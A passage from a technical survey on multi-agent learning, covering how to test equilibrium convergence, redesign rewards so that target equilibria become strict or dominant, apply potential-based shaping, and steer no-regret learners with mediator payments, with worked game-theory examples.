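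To test whether the learned policies were close to an equilibrium, they froze all agents but one, trained that agent further, and recorded how much its success rate rose. The last column of the table gives the sum of these gains over all agents. For each game, the table shows the learner and agent with the highest success rate in an initial evaluation, so it does not show typical performance.

| Game | Learner | Agent's success rate | Total gain found |
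|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit to a goal, 2 agents | PR2-IPPO | 97.9% | 0.000 |
| Pursuit and capture, 2 agents | PR2-IPPO | 100% | 0.000 |
| Pursuit to a goal, 3 agents | PR2-IQL | 97.5% | 0.008 |
| Pursuit and capture, 3 agents | IQL | 96.9% | 0.002 |
| Coins | IPPO | 50.3% | 0.044 |
| Repeated stag hunt | Nash-Q | 100% | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest, 4 agents | IQL | 81.7% | 0.206 |
| Territory | IQL | 92.3% | 0.031 |

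In seven of the eight games, the gains add up to less than 0.05, the paper's tolerance for an approximate equilibrium. But further training may miss a profitable deviation, as it did in the two-agent capture game. The guard never caught the intruder in the final evaluation, and training it further brought no improvement. Yet the paper calculates a minimax success rate of about 13% for the guard, which means that the best guard strategy would catch any intruder at least that often. The learned policies were therefore not an approximate equilibrium, even though the measured gain was zero. The paper also puts the margin of sampling error at about 0.52 for 32 test episodes and two agents, which is ten times the tolerance.

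Nash-Q finished only on the stag hunt. It reached the 96-hour time limit in the other games, which shows how poorly the method scales. Its success in the stag hunt is weak evidence that agents find good equilibria by themselves, because the researchers had programmed it to select the equilibrium with the highest total value. Both agents also received the same reward, for sustained cooperation, so hunting hares, the safe option, earned them nothing by itself.

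The experiment doesn't test strictness, and its rewards create many ties. In Territory, for instance, an agent succeeds by claiming a resource first. After the first claim, neither agent can change the result, so no policy is strictly better than another in those states.

Claims that deep learners have converged need similar care in macroeconomics. Rawat reviews the use of these learners in macroeconomic models and concludes that "convergence" generally means that training stopped changing the policy, not that the policy provably reached an equilibrium. Several of the models have more than one equilibrium, and the initial policies or training schedule determine which one the agents reach. Rawat notes that none of these papers tests whether the result holds with a different initialisation.

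## Choosing rewards that make the target strict

Because strict equilibria attract learners, a designer can try to choose rewards that make the target equilibrium strict. The methods below fix the rewards before training starts.

### The smallest change that works

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate, but an agent that switches to D alone earns 5. Suppose the designer wants (C, C) to be strict with a margin of $m$ and wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Write $r_i^0$ for agent $i$'s old rewards and $r_i$ for its new ones. If all rewards must stay between 0 and 5, the problem is

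$$\min_r \sum_{i}\sum_{a} |r_i(a) - r_i^0(a)|$$

subject to

$$r_1(C,C) - r_1(D,C) \ge m, \qquad r_2(C,C) - r_2(C,D) \ge m, \qquad 0 \le r_i(a) \le 5.$$

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even for large tables. Here we can solve it by hand. An agent currently gains 2 by deviating, so the designer has to shift the comparison by $2 + m$ for each agent, and one unit of change shifts it by at most one unit. The smallest total change is therefore $4 + 2m$, or 6 for a margin of 1. The designer can lower the 5 to 2, raise the 3 to 5 and lower the 5 to 4, or choose something in between. The first option gives this table:

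| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The designer has to specify a positive margin. A total change of 4 to the rewards makes the target a weak equilibrium. Making it strict takes a larger change, but for any strict table there is another with a smaller change and a smaller margin, so no strict table has the smallest change. The solver also never provides more margin than the designer asked for, so the designer has to decide in advance how much is needed, given how much the agents explore and how noisy their rewards are.

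*Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for matrix games and Markov games under several definitions of cost. The sum above is its offline cost. Its online cost weights each change by how often agents that follow the target would encounter it. In the prisoner's dilemma, such agents only ever receive the rewards at (C, C), so the designer can lower the 5 to 0 and get a margin of 3 with an online cost of zero. But agents that are still learning will often receive the other rewards too. If there are no old rewards to preserve, the designer can maximise the agents' total reward at the target, or the reward of the agent that earns least.

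### Randomised targets

A mixed Nash equilibrium can't be strict under any rewards. McMahan and colleagues show that an equilibrium with randomised behaviour can still be strict if the agents follow correlated recommendations. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own action, and no agent gains by disobeying. The equilibrium is strict if disobeying any recommendation lowers the agent's expected reward.

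For example, suppose two guards can each stay at a gate or go on patrol. The designer wants their movements to be unpredictable but never wants the gate left empty. The mediator tells both guards to stay with probability 1/2, only the first to patrol with probability 1/4, and only the second to patrol with probability 1/4. A guard told to patrol knows that the other is staying. A guard told to stay believes that the other is staying with probability 2/3 and patrolling with probability 1/3.

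McMahan and colleagues prove that some reward table makes such a distribution a strict correlated equilibrium if and only if, for each agent, being told to play different actions implies different beliefs about what the others will do. If two recommendations imply the same belief, the agent ranks the two actions the same way after either one, so it can't strictly prefer the recommended action in both cases.

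If the beliefs differ, the following rewards work:

$$u_i(j, a_{-i}) = \frac{\sigma_{ij}(a_{-i})}{\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}(a_{-i})$ is the probability that the others play $a_{-i}$ when the mediator tells agent $i$ to play $j$, and $\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. Actions that the mediator never recommends earn 0. An agent told to play $j$ loses $\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert (1 - \cos\theta)$ by playing another recommended action $k$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $\sigma_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ik}$. The loss is positive whenever these vectors differ.

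With these rewards, a guard who stays earns 0.894 if the other stays and 0.447 if the other patrols. A guard who patrols earns 1 if the other stays and 0 otherwise. Disobeying an instruction to stay lowers a guard's reward by 0.079 on average, and disobeying an instruction to patrol lowers it by 0.106.

This kind of strictness can matter for learning if each agent observes its recommendation and learns which action to take for each possible recommendation. The agents are then playing a larger game, in which a pure strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each recommendation. Everyone following their recommendations is a strict equilibrium of this game, so FTRL agents that choose among these rules converge to it if they start close enough. But the guards may also learn to ignore the mediator, because one guard always staying and the other always patrolling is also a strict equilibrium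 under the same rewards.

More behaviour can be strict in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because an agent must choose between following the mediator and playing a fixed action before it hears its recommendation. Behaviour can be made strict if each agent has only one possible recommendation, or has two that imply different beliefs about the other agents' actions. However, strictness in this sense doesn't attract learners. In Boone and Mertikopoulos's four-action game, the even mix of (B, B) and (D, D) is a strict coarse correlated equilibrium with a margin of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, although both actions are strictly dominated.

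### How large the margin can be

If all rewards must lie between $-B$ and $B$, the largest possible margin for a pure target is $2B$. McMahan and colleagues reach it by giving every agent $B$ at the target and $-B$ everywhere else.

Randomised targets allow smaller margins than pure ones. For the guards with $B = 1$, a pure target would allow a margin of 2. For the randomised target, the construction above guarantees only 0.079, and a linear program that maximises the margin reaches 0.4. The program's rewards give a guard 1 for staying while the other patrols and −1 if both patrol. If the other stays, patrolling earns 0.4 more than staying.

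Learning can be hard even when the margin is as large as possible. Suppose each agent receives $B$ when everyone plays the target and $-B$ otherwise. An agent then benefits from playing its part only when all the others play theirs. With ten agents that start by choosing between two actions at random, the other nine all do so in about one round out of 512, so the target action's average advantage is only about $0.004B$. The designer could instead reward each agent with $B$ for its own target action and $-B$ for any other action. The margin is still $2B$, but the target action now has that advantage whatever the others do.

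#### Markov games

McMahan and colleagues show that a target in a Markov game can be made strict if its behaviour in every state and time step meets the condition for a matrix game. Their proof uses part of the allowed reward to cancel each action's effect on future rewards, so the designer can treat each step as a separate matrix game. The margin they guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. Pure targets don't need this cancellation. If each agent receives $B$ for its own target action and $-B$ otherwise in every state, all states are worth the same to an agent that complies, and a single deviation always lowers its reward by $2B$.

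Choosing rewards is harder if the designer wants to change an existing reward function as little as possible. McMahan and colleagues warn that a designer who solves one stage at a time can miss the best solution or wrongly conclude that none exists. In the earlier two-state example with $w = 1.125$, an agent loses nothing in the long run by playing B in the normal state. The designer can create a margin of 0.1 by lowering the agent's reward for playing B by 0.1, or by lowering its reward for following the target in the recovery state by 0.125, which the discount factor of 0.8 reduces to 0.1.

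Suppose each agent had three alternatives to A that all worked like B. The first method would need three changes adding up to 0.3 per agent, while the second would still need only one change of 0.125. A designer who looked at the recovery state alone would find the target already strict there and leave its rewards unchanged. McMahan and colleagues avoid this by solving for all the rewards at once. Because the target policy is fixed, long-run rewards are linear in the immediate rewards, so a single linear program is enough.

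### Rational agents and learning agents

McMahan and colleagues argue that strictness makes behaviour predictable because a rational agent that expects everyone else to follow the target has only one best choice. The designer can announce the target, and the agents can check for themselves that it is strict.

They extend the argument to agents that accept any strategy within $\epsilon$ of the best one, which requires a margin greater than $\epsilon$. For pure targets, the guarantee covers only deviations that never use the target action, because an agent that deviates occasionally may lose no more than $\epsilon$. For example, with a margin of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent could play D in 10% of rounds and lose only 0.1 on average.

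The argument is about rational agents who know the target, and McMahan and colleagues don't train any agents. In the redesigned prisoner's dilemma, (D, D) is also a strict equilibrium with a margin of 1. Rational agents would know from the announcement which equilibrium to play, but two learners that each start by playing C less than half the time will end at (D, D).

### Strict, unique or dominant

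To remove (D, D), the designer must make at least one agent prefer C when the other plays D. That agent earns 0 from C and 1 from D, so making C earn 1 more than D requires a further change of 2. C is then strictly dominant for this agent, and once it has learned to play C, the other agent's best response is also C. (C, C) is therefore the only equilibrium. If the designer makes the same change for the other agent, C becomes strictly dominant for both.

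The table compares these options. The last column assumes policy gradient with small steps and starting probabilities drawn uniformly at random.

| Requirement for (C, C) | Margin | Total change | Chance of reaching (C, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1 | 4.2 | 2% |
| Strict | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| Strict | 3 | 10 | 88% |
| Strict and the only equilibrium | 1 | 8 | 100% |
| Strictly dominant | 1 | 10 | 100% |

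In this game, making (C, C) an equilibrium requires a reward change of 4, and making it strict with a margin of 0.1 adds only 0.2. But a small margin is of little use while (D, D) remains an equilibrium, and removing (D, D) takes a smaller change than raising the margin to 3.

Removing rival equilibria is harder in larger games. Strictness only requires comparing the target with joint actions in which one agent deviates, but to establish uniqueness the designer has to rule out every other equilibrium, including mixed ones. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, therefore look for strict dominance in games that aren't zero-sum. They acknowledge that this can be more than the designer needs, and give this example:

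| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

Left is strictly dominant for the column agent, and Top is the row agent's only best response to Left. So (Top, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium, even though Top ties with Bottom against Right.

Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, distinguish optimistic designers, who want to improve the best equilibrium, from pessimistic ones, who want to improve the worst. For games that continue forever and rewards that can depend on past play, they prove that both problems are computationally hard in general. A designer who only checks that the target is an equilibrium is in effect an optimist. The pessimistic problem is more relevant when learners may start anywhere.

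#### Zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium is the only equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so if a second equilibrium existed, one agent could switch to its strategy from that equilibrium without loss, and the target would not be strict. Han and colleagues point out that a strict equilibrium is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The joint play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so in the long run the learners will play a strict target in almost all rounds, wherever they start. The same is true of a strictly dominant target in any matrix game.

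A target that is the only equilibrium but is not strict comes with weaker guarantees. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* shows how to make a pure or mixed target the only equilibrium of a zero-sum Markov game while keeping its value to the agents within a chosen range. The method solves a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints, then randomly perturbs the rewards. The paper proves that the total cost of modifying the game is close to the minimum.

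Suppose a designer wants both agents in matching pennies to play heads 60% of the time. The designer can achieve this equilibrium by changing the amount at stake when both show heads from 1 to 1/3. If the opponent plays heads 60% of the time, the matching agent earns an average of $0.6 \times 1/3 - 0.4 = -0.2$ from heads and $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$ from tails, so it is indifferent between them. A similar calculation shows that the opponent is indifferent too. Both agents playing heads 60% of the time is the only equilibrium, but because it is mixed, only the average play of plain FTRL agents will approach it.

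### Strict dominance and no-regret learners

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, give a formula that makes any pure target strictly dominant if its rewards aren't already at the edge of the allowed range. Let $r_i^*$ be agent $i$'s original reward at the target, $M$ the number of agents, and $k$ the number of agents playing their target actions in a given joint action. In terms of rewards rather than the losses that Ma and colleagues use, agent $i$ receives

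$$r_i = \begin{cases} r_i^* + (1 - k/M)\,\rho & \text{if it plays its target action} \\ r_i^* - (k/M)\,\rho & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is at most the distance from the target's rewards to the nearest bound. Whatever the others do, an agent earns $(1 - 1/M)\rho$ more from its target action than from any other.

In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards between 0 and 5, $\rho$ can be 2. The formula then gives this table, where C always earns 1 more than D:

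| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The rewards change by 18 in total, while dominance with the same margin requires a change of at least 10. Ma and colleagues also suggest keeping any original reward that already favours the target more than the formula does. This leaves the rewards at (D, D) unchanged and reduces the total change to 14.

Ma and colleagues count a change as a cost only in rounds when agents receive the changed reward. The formula does not change the rewards at the target, so the designer incurs no cost once the agents have learned to play the target.

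They do learn it, because each time an agent plays D, it earns exactly 1 less than it would have earned from C. The number of times it has played D therefore equals its regret. If each agent's expected regret after 100,000 rounds is 1,000, they miss (C, C) in at most 2,000 rounds on average, or 2% of the total. In general, the bound on missed rounds is the sum of the agents' expected regrets divided by the margin, so halving the margin doubles the bound.

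This argument works for every no-regret method and every starting point, and it doesn't require small steps. It fails if the target is only a strict equilibrium, because agents that always play (D, D) in the first redesigned table have no regret. Ma and colleagues simulated a similar prisoner's dilemma using EXP3.P, a no-regret method for agents that see only their own rewards. The agents played the target in 85% of rounds when runs lasted 10,000 rounds, and in 99% when they lasted 10 million.

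### Rewards from a finite set

Designers can't always set rewards to arbitrary numbers. A game may allow only wins, draws and losses, or an employer may have only five grades. Han and colleagues look for the smallest change to the rewards when each one has to come from a finite set. They call this the game changer problem.

Their main example is a zero-sum game in which each entry is the row agent's reward and the column agent's loss:

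| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is (Top, Left) and the allowed values are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The target is a weak equilibrium because the row agent would also earn 0 by switching to Bottom. To make it strict, the entry at (Top, Left) must be greater than the one below it and less than the one to its right. The designer can raise the target's own entry to 1, giving 0 < 1 < 2, or lower the entry at (Bottom, Left) to −1, giving −1 < 0 < 2. Either option changes one entry by 1, which is the smallest change that makes the target strict.

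Both solutions have a margin of 1, but a designer may prefer one to the other. Raising the target's entry transfers 1 from the column agent to the row agent in every round after they have learned the target. Lowering the other entry doesn't change rewards at the target, and it makes the column agent lose 2 by deviating, compared with 1 in the other solution.

When rewards must come from a finite set, the designer doesn't need to choose an arbitrary small margin, because the smallest possible margin is the gap between two allowed values. To find the best table for a zero-sum game, Han and colleagues try each allowed value for the target's entry. If a deviation is too attractive, they move its entry to the nearest allowed value that makes it unprofitable. They then keep the table with the smallest penalty for changing the rewards. The designer can repeat this for every possible target and choose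 the one with the highest value after subtracting the penalty. In experiments on random games with six actions per agent and ten allowed values, the target was always the only Nash equilibrium, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether learners reached it.

In a zero-sum game where both agents have at least two actions, a strict equilibrium needs at least three different values in the payoff matrix, because the target's entry has to lie strictly between two others. A game with only wins and losses therefore can't have one. Without the zero-sum condition, two values are enough even for strict dominance, because the designer can give each agent a reward of 1 for its own target action and 0 otherwise.

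Ma and colleagues handle restricted rewards differently, drawing each one at random from the two extreme values. If the allowed range runs from 0 to 5, an agent that should receive 3 gets 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average is correct, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4. An agent therefore needs on the order of six tries of each action to detect a margin of 1, and about 600 to detect a margin of 0.1.

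### Targets that fixed rewards can't easily make strict

Reward bounds can rule out a cheap solution. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the target is for the row agent to play rock and the column agent to play paper. The row agent then gets −1 in every round, and if that is the lowest reward allowed, no deviation can make it worse off. The designer has to raise the row agent's reward at the target, and this cost continues after the agents have learned. (Ma and colleagues reduce it with rewards that change over time.)

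The designer must also know the target action in every state to write these rewards. Someone who knows the whole target policy and controls the agents' code could program them to follow it instead. Fixed strict rewards are therefore most useful when other people control the agents. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses road tolls to direct traffic.

### Potential-based shaping

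Designers who know roughly which states are good, but not the whole target policy, often use reward shaping, which adds bonuses to guide the agents. Potential-based shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. It is unrelated to the potential function of a potential game. When an agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$, it receives a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

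Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that this leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive such bonuses. Along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An agent's long-run reward from the starting state therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agents do. Its loss from deviating stays the same too, so potential-based shaping can't make a weak target strict or increase its margin.

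Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learner with these bonuses behaves exactly like one without them that starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimate for every action in state $s$. This doesn't favour any action at first, because all the estimates in a state rise equally. But when an agent tries an action that leads to a state with a high potential, its estimate for that action goes up.

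Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a coordination game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path, with a reward of 9, and a risky state. In the risky state, both agents choose between two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If both choose at random, they average 0, so the safe path looks much better early in training. In the best equilibria, the first agent enters the risky state and the two agents' actions match.

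The researchers trained Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents learned a best equilibrium 72% of the time. In a second version, the potentials were 5 for the starting state, 10 for the risky state, 15 for the state after a match and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 1$, agents received a bonus of 5 for entering the risky state, then another 5 if they matched or −10 if they didn't. With these bonuses, they learned a best equilibrium in every run. If the potential counts as zero once an episode ends, the bonuses add up to −5 on every path, including the safe one, so they don't change which policy is best.

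Potentials did harm when Devlin and Kudenko instead gave the 15 to the state after a mismatch. The agents never learned a best equilibrium and took the safe path. They did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium. In another test, the researchers dropped potentials and rewarded agents with 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for reaching the mismatch state. Mismatching then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe path, and the agents learned to mismatch.

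Shaping is therefore most useful when combined with the other methods. The designer can first change the rewards to make the target strict and then choose potentials that lead the agents towards it. The second step doesn't work in a matrix game, which has only one state, so the bonus is the same for every action.

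## Paying agents while they learn

A designer who can't set the reward table in advance may still be able to pay agents while they learn. Zhang and colleagues call this the steering problem in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. A mediator watches no-regret learners play the same game for $T$ rounds and adds payments to their rewards to steer them to the desired equilibrium. It can pay agents but not fine them. It knows the game and an upper bound on each agent's regret, but not how the agents learn. The goal is for both the share of rounds spent off that equilibrium and the average payment per round to go to zero as $T$ grows.

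### Promises that cost nothing

The approach builds on k-implementation, which Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. An outsider promises payments that make a target joint action weakly dominant, and $k$ is the amount the outsider has to pay when everyone complies. If the target is a pure Nash equilibrium, $k$ can be zero. Otherwise, some agent gains by deviating while the others comply, so the outsider has to pay that agent even when everyone complies.

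In the example game, suppose the mediator promises each agent $c$ for playing A in a round when the other plays B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | c, 1−d |
| **B** | 1−d, c | b, b |

An agent now earns $d$ more from A than from B if its partner plays A, and $c-b$ more if its partner plays B. If $d$ is positive and $c$ is greater than $b$, A is strictly dominant, and the mediator pays nothing at (A, A). With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$, policy gradient on the original rewards misses the target from 92% of starting points. With a promise of $c = 0.5$, A is better by 0.1 whatever the partner does, so policy gradient reaches the target from every starting point.

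The same idea works in any matrix game with rewards between 0 and 1. The mediator promises to pay 1 to each agent that plays its target action in a round where at least one other agent doesn't. In such a round, complying earns at least 1, and no other action can earn more. When all the others comply, an agent receives no payment, but it can't gain by deviating because the target is an equilibrium.

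### A small bonus for complying

With $d = 0$ and $c$ above $b$, A is only weakly dominant, and no-regret learners may never settle on it. Suppose the row agent plays A and the column agent plays B. The row agent earns $c$, more than the $b$ it would earn from B, and the column agent would earn 1 from either action. Neither has any regret, so they can continue like this forever, with the mediator paying $c$ in every round.

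Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action, whatever the others do. The target action is then strictly dominant with a margin of at least $\alpha$. But the mediator has to pay the bonus even when all agents play their target actions, so it must balance a wider margin against larger payments when choosing $\alpha$.

Take two agents whose regret, including payments, is at most $R$ after $T$ rounds. Each deviation adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret, so each agent deviates at most $R/\alpha$ times. An agent receives the bonus in at most all the rounds and the compensation of 1 only when its partner deviates. Its average payment is therefore at most

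$$\alpha + \frac{R}{\alpha T}.$$

A larger bonus raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $\alpha = \sqrt{R/T}$. The table shows the bounds for $T = 10{,}000$ and $R = 100$.

| Bonus $\alpha$ | Rounds in which an agent deviates | Average payment to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | at most 50% | at most 0.52 |
| 0.1 | at most 10% | at most 0.20 |
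| 0.5 | at most 2% | at most 0.52 |

For typical no-regret methods, $R$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the best bonus is of order $T^{-1/4}$. The mediator keeps the bonus fixed during a run but sets a smaller one for longer runs. The share of rounds off target and the average payment then both fall like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$.

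The theorem covers both strict and weak targets, but the same argument gives a better rate for strict ones. If the target has a margin of $m$, the mediator can drop the bonus and promise $1 + m$ instead of 1 for complying when others do not. The target action is then better by at least $m$ in every round, and the mediator pays only when somebody deviates. The bounds on how often agents deviate and on their average payment both fall like $T^{-1/2}$, so halving them takes only four times as many rounds. In the example game with $d = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, over 100 million rounds with a regret bound of 10,000, each agent deviates in at most 0.1% of rounds and receives at most 0.0005 per round on average. The bonus scheme for a weak target guarantees only upper bounds of 1% and 0.02.

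### Why a fixed total budget fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator with a fixed total budget cannot steer every group of no-regret learners, however long it has. The example game shows why. Suppose $b = 0.4$ and the mediator can spend 10 in total. The agents follow a simple rule:

1. If (B, B) is an equilibrium of the game with this round's payments added, they play it.
2. If it isn't, the mediator must be offering one of them more than 0.4 for playing A while the other plays B. They play that pair and take the money.

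The agents can collect fewer than 25 times before the budget runs out. After that, they play (B, B) forever. Only the rounds in which they collect can add to their regret, so the total stays below a fixed number, while a no-regret learner's allowance grows like $\sqrt{T}$. (In the proof, the agents first spend some rounds playing whatever is an equilibrium with the current payments, which adds no regret, until the allowance is large enough.)

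Few real learners would respond at once to each new offer, as these agents do. A mediator that knows more about the learners can do better. Suppose both agents in the example game use exponential weights with $\eta = 0.1$, observe exact expected rewards and start by playing A 50% of the time. With $d = 0.1$ and a promise of $c = 0.5$, the log-odds of A rise by 0.01 per round. After 150 rounds, both agents play A about 82% of the time, just above the threshold of 80%, and the mediator has paid each about 16. The mediator can then stop paying, because the agents will continue to the target on their own.

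This works only because the target is strict. With $d = 0$, B becomes weakly dominant as soon as the payments stop, and the agents drift back to (B, B). So a mediator with a weak target may have to keep promising payments for as long as the agents keep learning, even if it rarely has to pay.

Someone who knows the learning rule may not need payments to steer the agents. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) gives conditions under which one player can steer such learners through its own choice of strategy alone.

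### Sequential games

In a sequential game such as poker, agents move at different times and may not know what the others have done. A strategy specifies an action for every situation an agent might face. If the mediator sees the agents' full strategies, steering is about as easy as in a matrix game. Zhang and colleagues have the mediator adjust each agent's reward to what it would have earned had the others complied. The mediator also adds enough to keep the total payment from becoming negative, plus a small bonus for compliance. The rate is again $T^{-1/4}$.

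Usually, though, the mediator sees only the path the agents played. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the payment per round is then enough for all games. Their proof uses a stag hunt with $n$ hunters, in which chance picks one of $n+1$ equally likely cases. Each hunter acts alone in one case, and gets 1/2 for choosing the hare and 0 for choosing the stag. In the remaining case, the hunters choose one after another, starting with a random hunter. If all choose the stag, each gets 1, but if anyone chooses the hare, the hunt ends and all get 0. The hunters never know which case they are in.

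The target is the best equilibrium, where everyone chooses the stag, but everyone choosing the hare is also an equilibrium. If the hunters are at the worse equilibrium, the mediator could pay a hunter for choosing the stag when acting alone. But the hunter would collect that payment just as often at the target, so the average payment would never fall to zero. The mediator could instead pay a hunter that starts the group hunt with the stag when the next hunter chooses the hare, which never happens at the target. However, a hunter is $n$ times less likely to start the group hunt than to act alone, so the payment has to be at least $n/2$ to make up for the lost hares. With 100 hunters, the payment is at least 50, although no reward in the game exceeds 1.

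Their solution lets the largest payment grow with the length of the run. If everyone complied along the path played, each agent gets a small bonus $\alpha$. If somebody deviated, each agent that complied gets a large payment $P$. These payments can't make the target dominant, so the proof has to deal with a circular problem, in which each agent's incentives are right only if the others already comply. The large payment solves this by making compliance so attractive when somebody else deviates that an agent considering deviating will nearly always face others who comply. Against them, the target strategy is a best response even without payments, and the bonus makes it strictly better.

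With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$ and $\alpha$ shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$. The distance from the target then falls like $T^{-1/4}$, but the average payment falls only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the payment takes 256 times as many rounds. The constants are also large, though Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise them. For a game with ten possible endings and a regret bound of exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem applies only from about 650 million rounds, and at that point it guarantees only an average payment of at most 2, twice the largest possible reward.

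### Mixed targets need recommendations

A mediator whose average payments shrink to zero cannot steer all no-regret learners to a mixed equilibrium unless it can also send them messages. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't. The mediator wants them to randomise evenly. Suppose the agents play a pure equilibrium of each round's paid game whenever there is one. If they match, they are not playing the target. For a mismatch to be an equilibrium, the mediator must pay each agent at least 2, because either could otherwise gain 2 by switching. If the paid game has no pure equilibrium, at least one agent must receive more than 2 at each mismatch. In every round, the agents therefore earn more than at the target or receive a substantial payment.

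Private recommendations, like those given to the two guards earlier, solve the problem. The mediator flips a coin to choose each agent's recommended action, and it can reward agents for following their recommendations just as it rewards them for playing a pure target action. This extends the results to every Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a broad class in which no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation and the mediator may know things that the agents don't. The rates stay the same, apart from constants that depend on the game.

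A mediator may have an objective, such as the highest total reward, rather than a particular target. It can compute the best equilibrium first and then steer towards it. If that takes too much computation, the mediator can use a no-regret method to improve its recommendations while it steers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the errors of this approach shrink as $T^{-1/6}$ over $T$ rounds in matrix games, or if the mediator sees complete strategies, so halving the errors takes 64 times as many rounds. They left open whether the approach can work in sequential games when the mediator sees only the path played.

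### Experiments with steering

Zhang and colleagues added payments to the stag hunt whose learning paths they had plotted. With the payments, the agents reached the better equilibrium even from starting points that had led to the worse one without them.

The researchers also tested the method for observed paths on four larger games:

| Game | Rules | Mediator's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | A simplified poker game, here with three players | First player's winnings |
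| Sheriff | A smuggler may load an illegal item and offer a bribe; a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo | Total reward |
| Battleship | Two players place ships on 2-by-2 grids and fire two shots each; losing a ship costs 2 | Total reward |
| Ridesharing | Two drivers compete for passengers on a road network and earn nothing if they arrive together | Total reward |

The agents learned with CFR+, a no-regret method for sequential games, and received no payments in the first ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues called the settings in their theorem "very extreme" and did not use them. Instead, they kept the large payment $P$ constant and adjusted the bonus according to how far the agents were from the target.

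The payments steered the agents towards the best result for the first player in Kuhn poker, and towards the highest total reward that an equilibrium allows in Sheriff, Battleship and Ridesharing. This held for every type of equilibrium tested. Larger values of $P$ sped up learning but cost more. In most cases, a $P$ of at most 8 was enough for the agents to reach the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

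These results are consistent with the theorem that constant payments are not enough. For any fixed limit on payments, there is some game in which payments within that limit are not enough, but such games have many players and situations that rarely arise. A designer with a particular game may therefore need much smaller payments than the theory suggests. However, all the agents in the four larger games used the same learning method, and the mediator knew all their rewards in advance.

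### When the mediator doesn't know the rewards

To compensate an agent correctly, a mediator has to know what the agent gains by deviating. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* why a mediator can fail to find this out by raising the payment for an action until the agent starts playing it. A no-regret learner's behaviour depends on past payments as well as current ones. An agent that has already earned 1,000 more than any fixed action would have earned can ignore its incentives for the next 1,000 rounds and still have no regret.

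The solution is a zero-sum game between the mediator and the agent. The agent tries to maximise its reward plus payment, while the mediator chooses payments to minimise that sum. In equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the differences between the agent's rewards. If action A gives the agent 0.5 more reward than action B, the mediator pays 0.5 more for B on average. The mediator also uses a no-regret method, so its average payments approach this equilibrium, and it can infer the agent's preferences from them.

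This reveals only the differences between an agent's rewards, which are all the mediator needs. With several agents, the mediator sends signals that separate the learning problems. The method assumes that each agent has no regret over the rounds with the same signal. The number of rounds needed to learn the differences to within $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomially with the number of joint actions. The total payment needed is proportional to the number of rounds.

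In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) also test payments, but they use a new signal for each test. They assume that an agent learns separately for each signal, so earlier tests don't affect later ones. Suppose a single agent earns 0.7 more from A than from B, and the mediator knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. The mediator offers 0.25 for playing B in one test and 0.75 in another. If the agent's regret after $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$, each test lasts 256 rounds.

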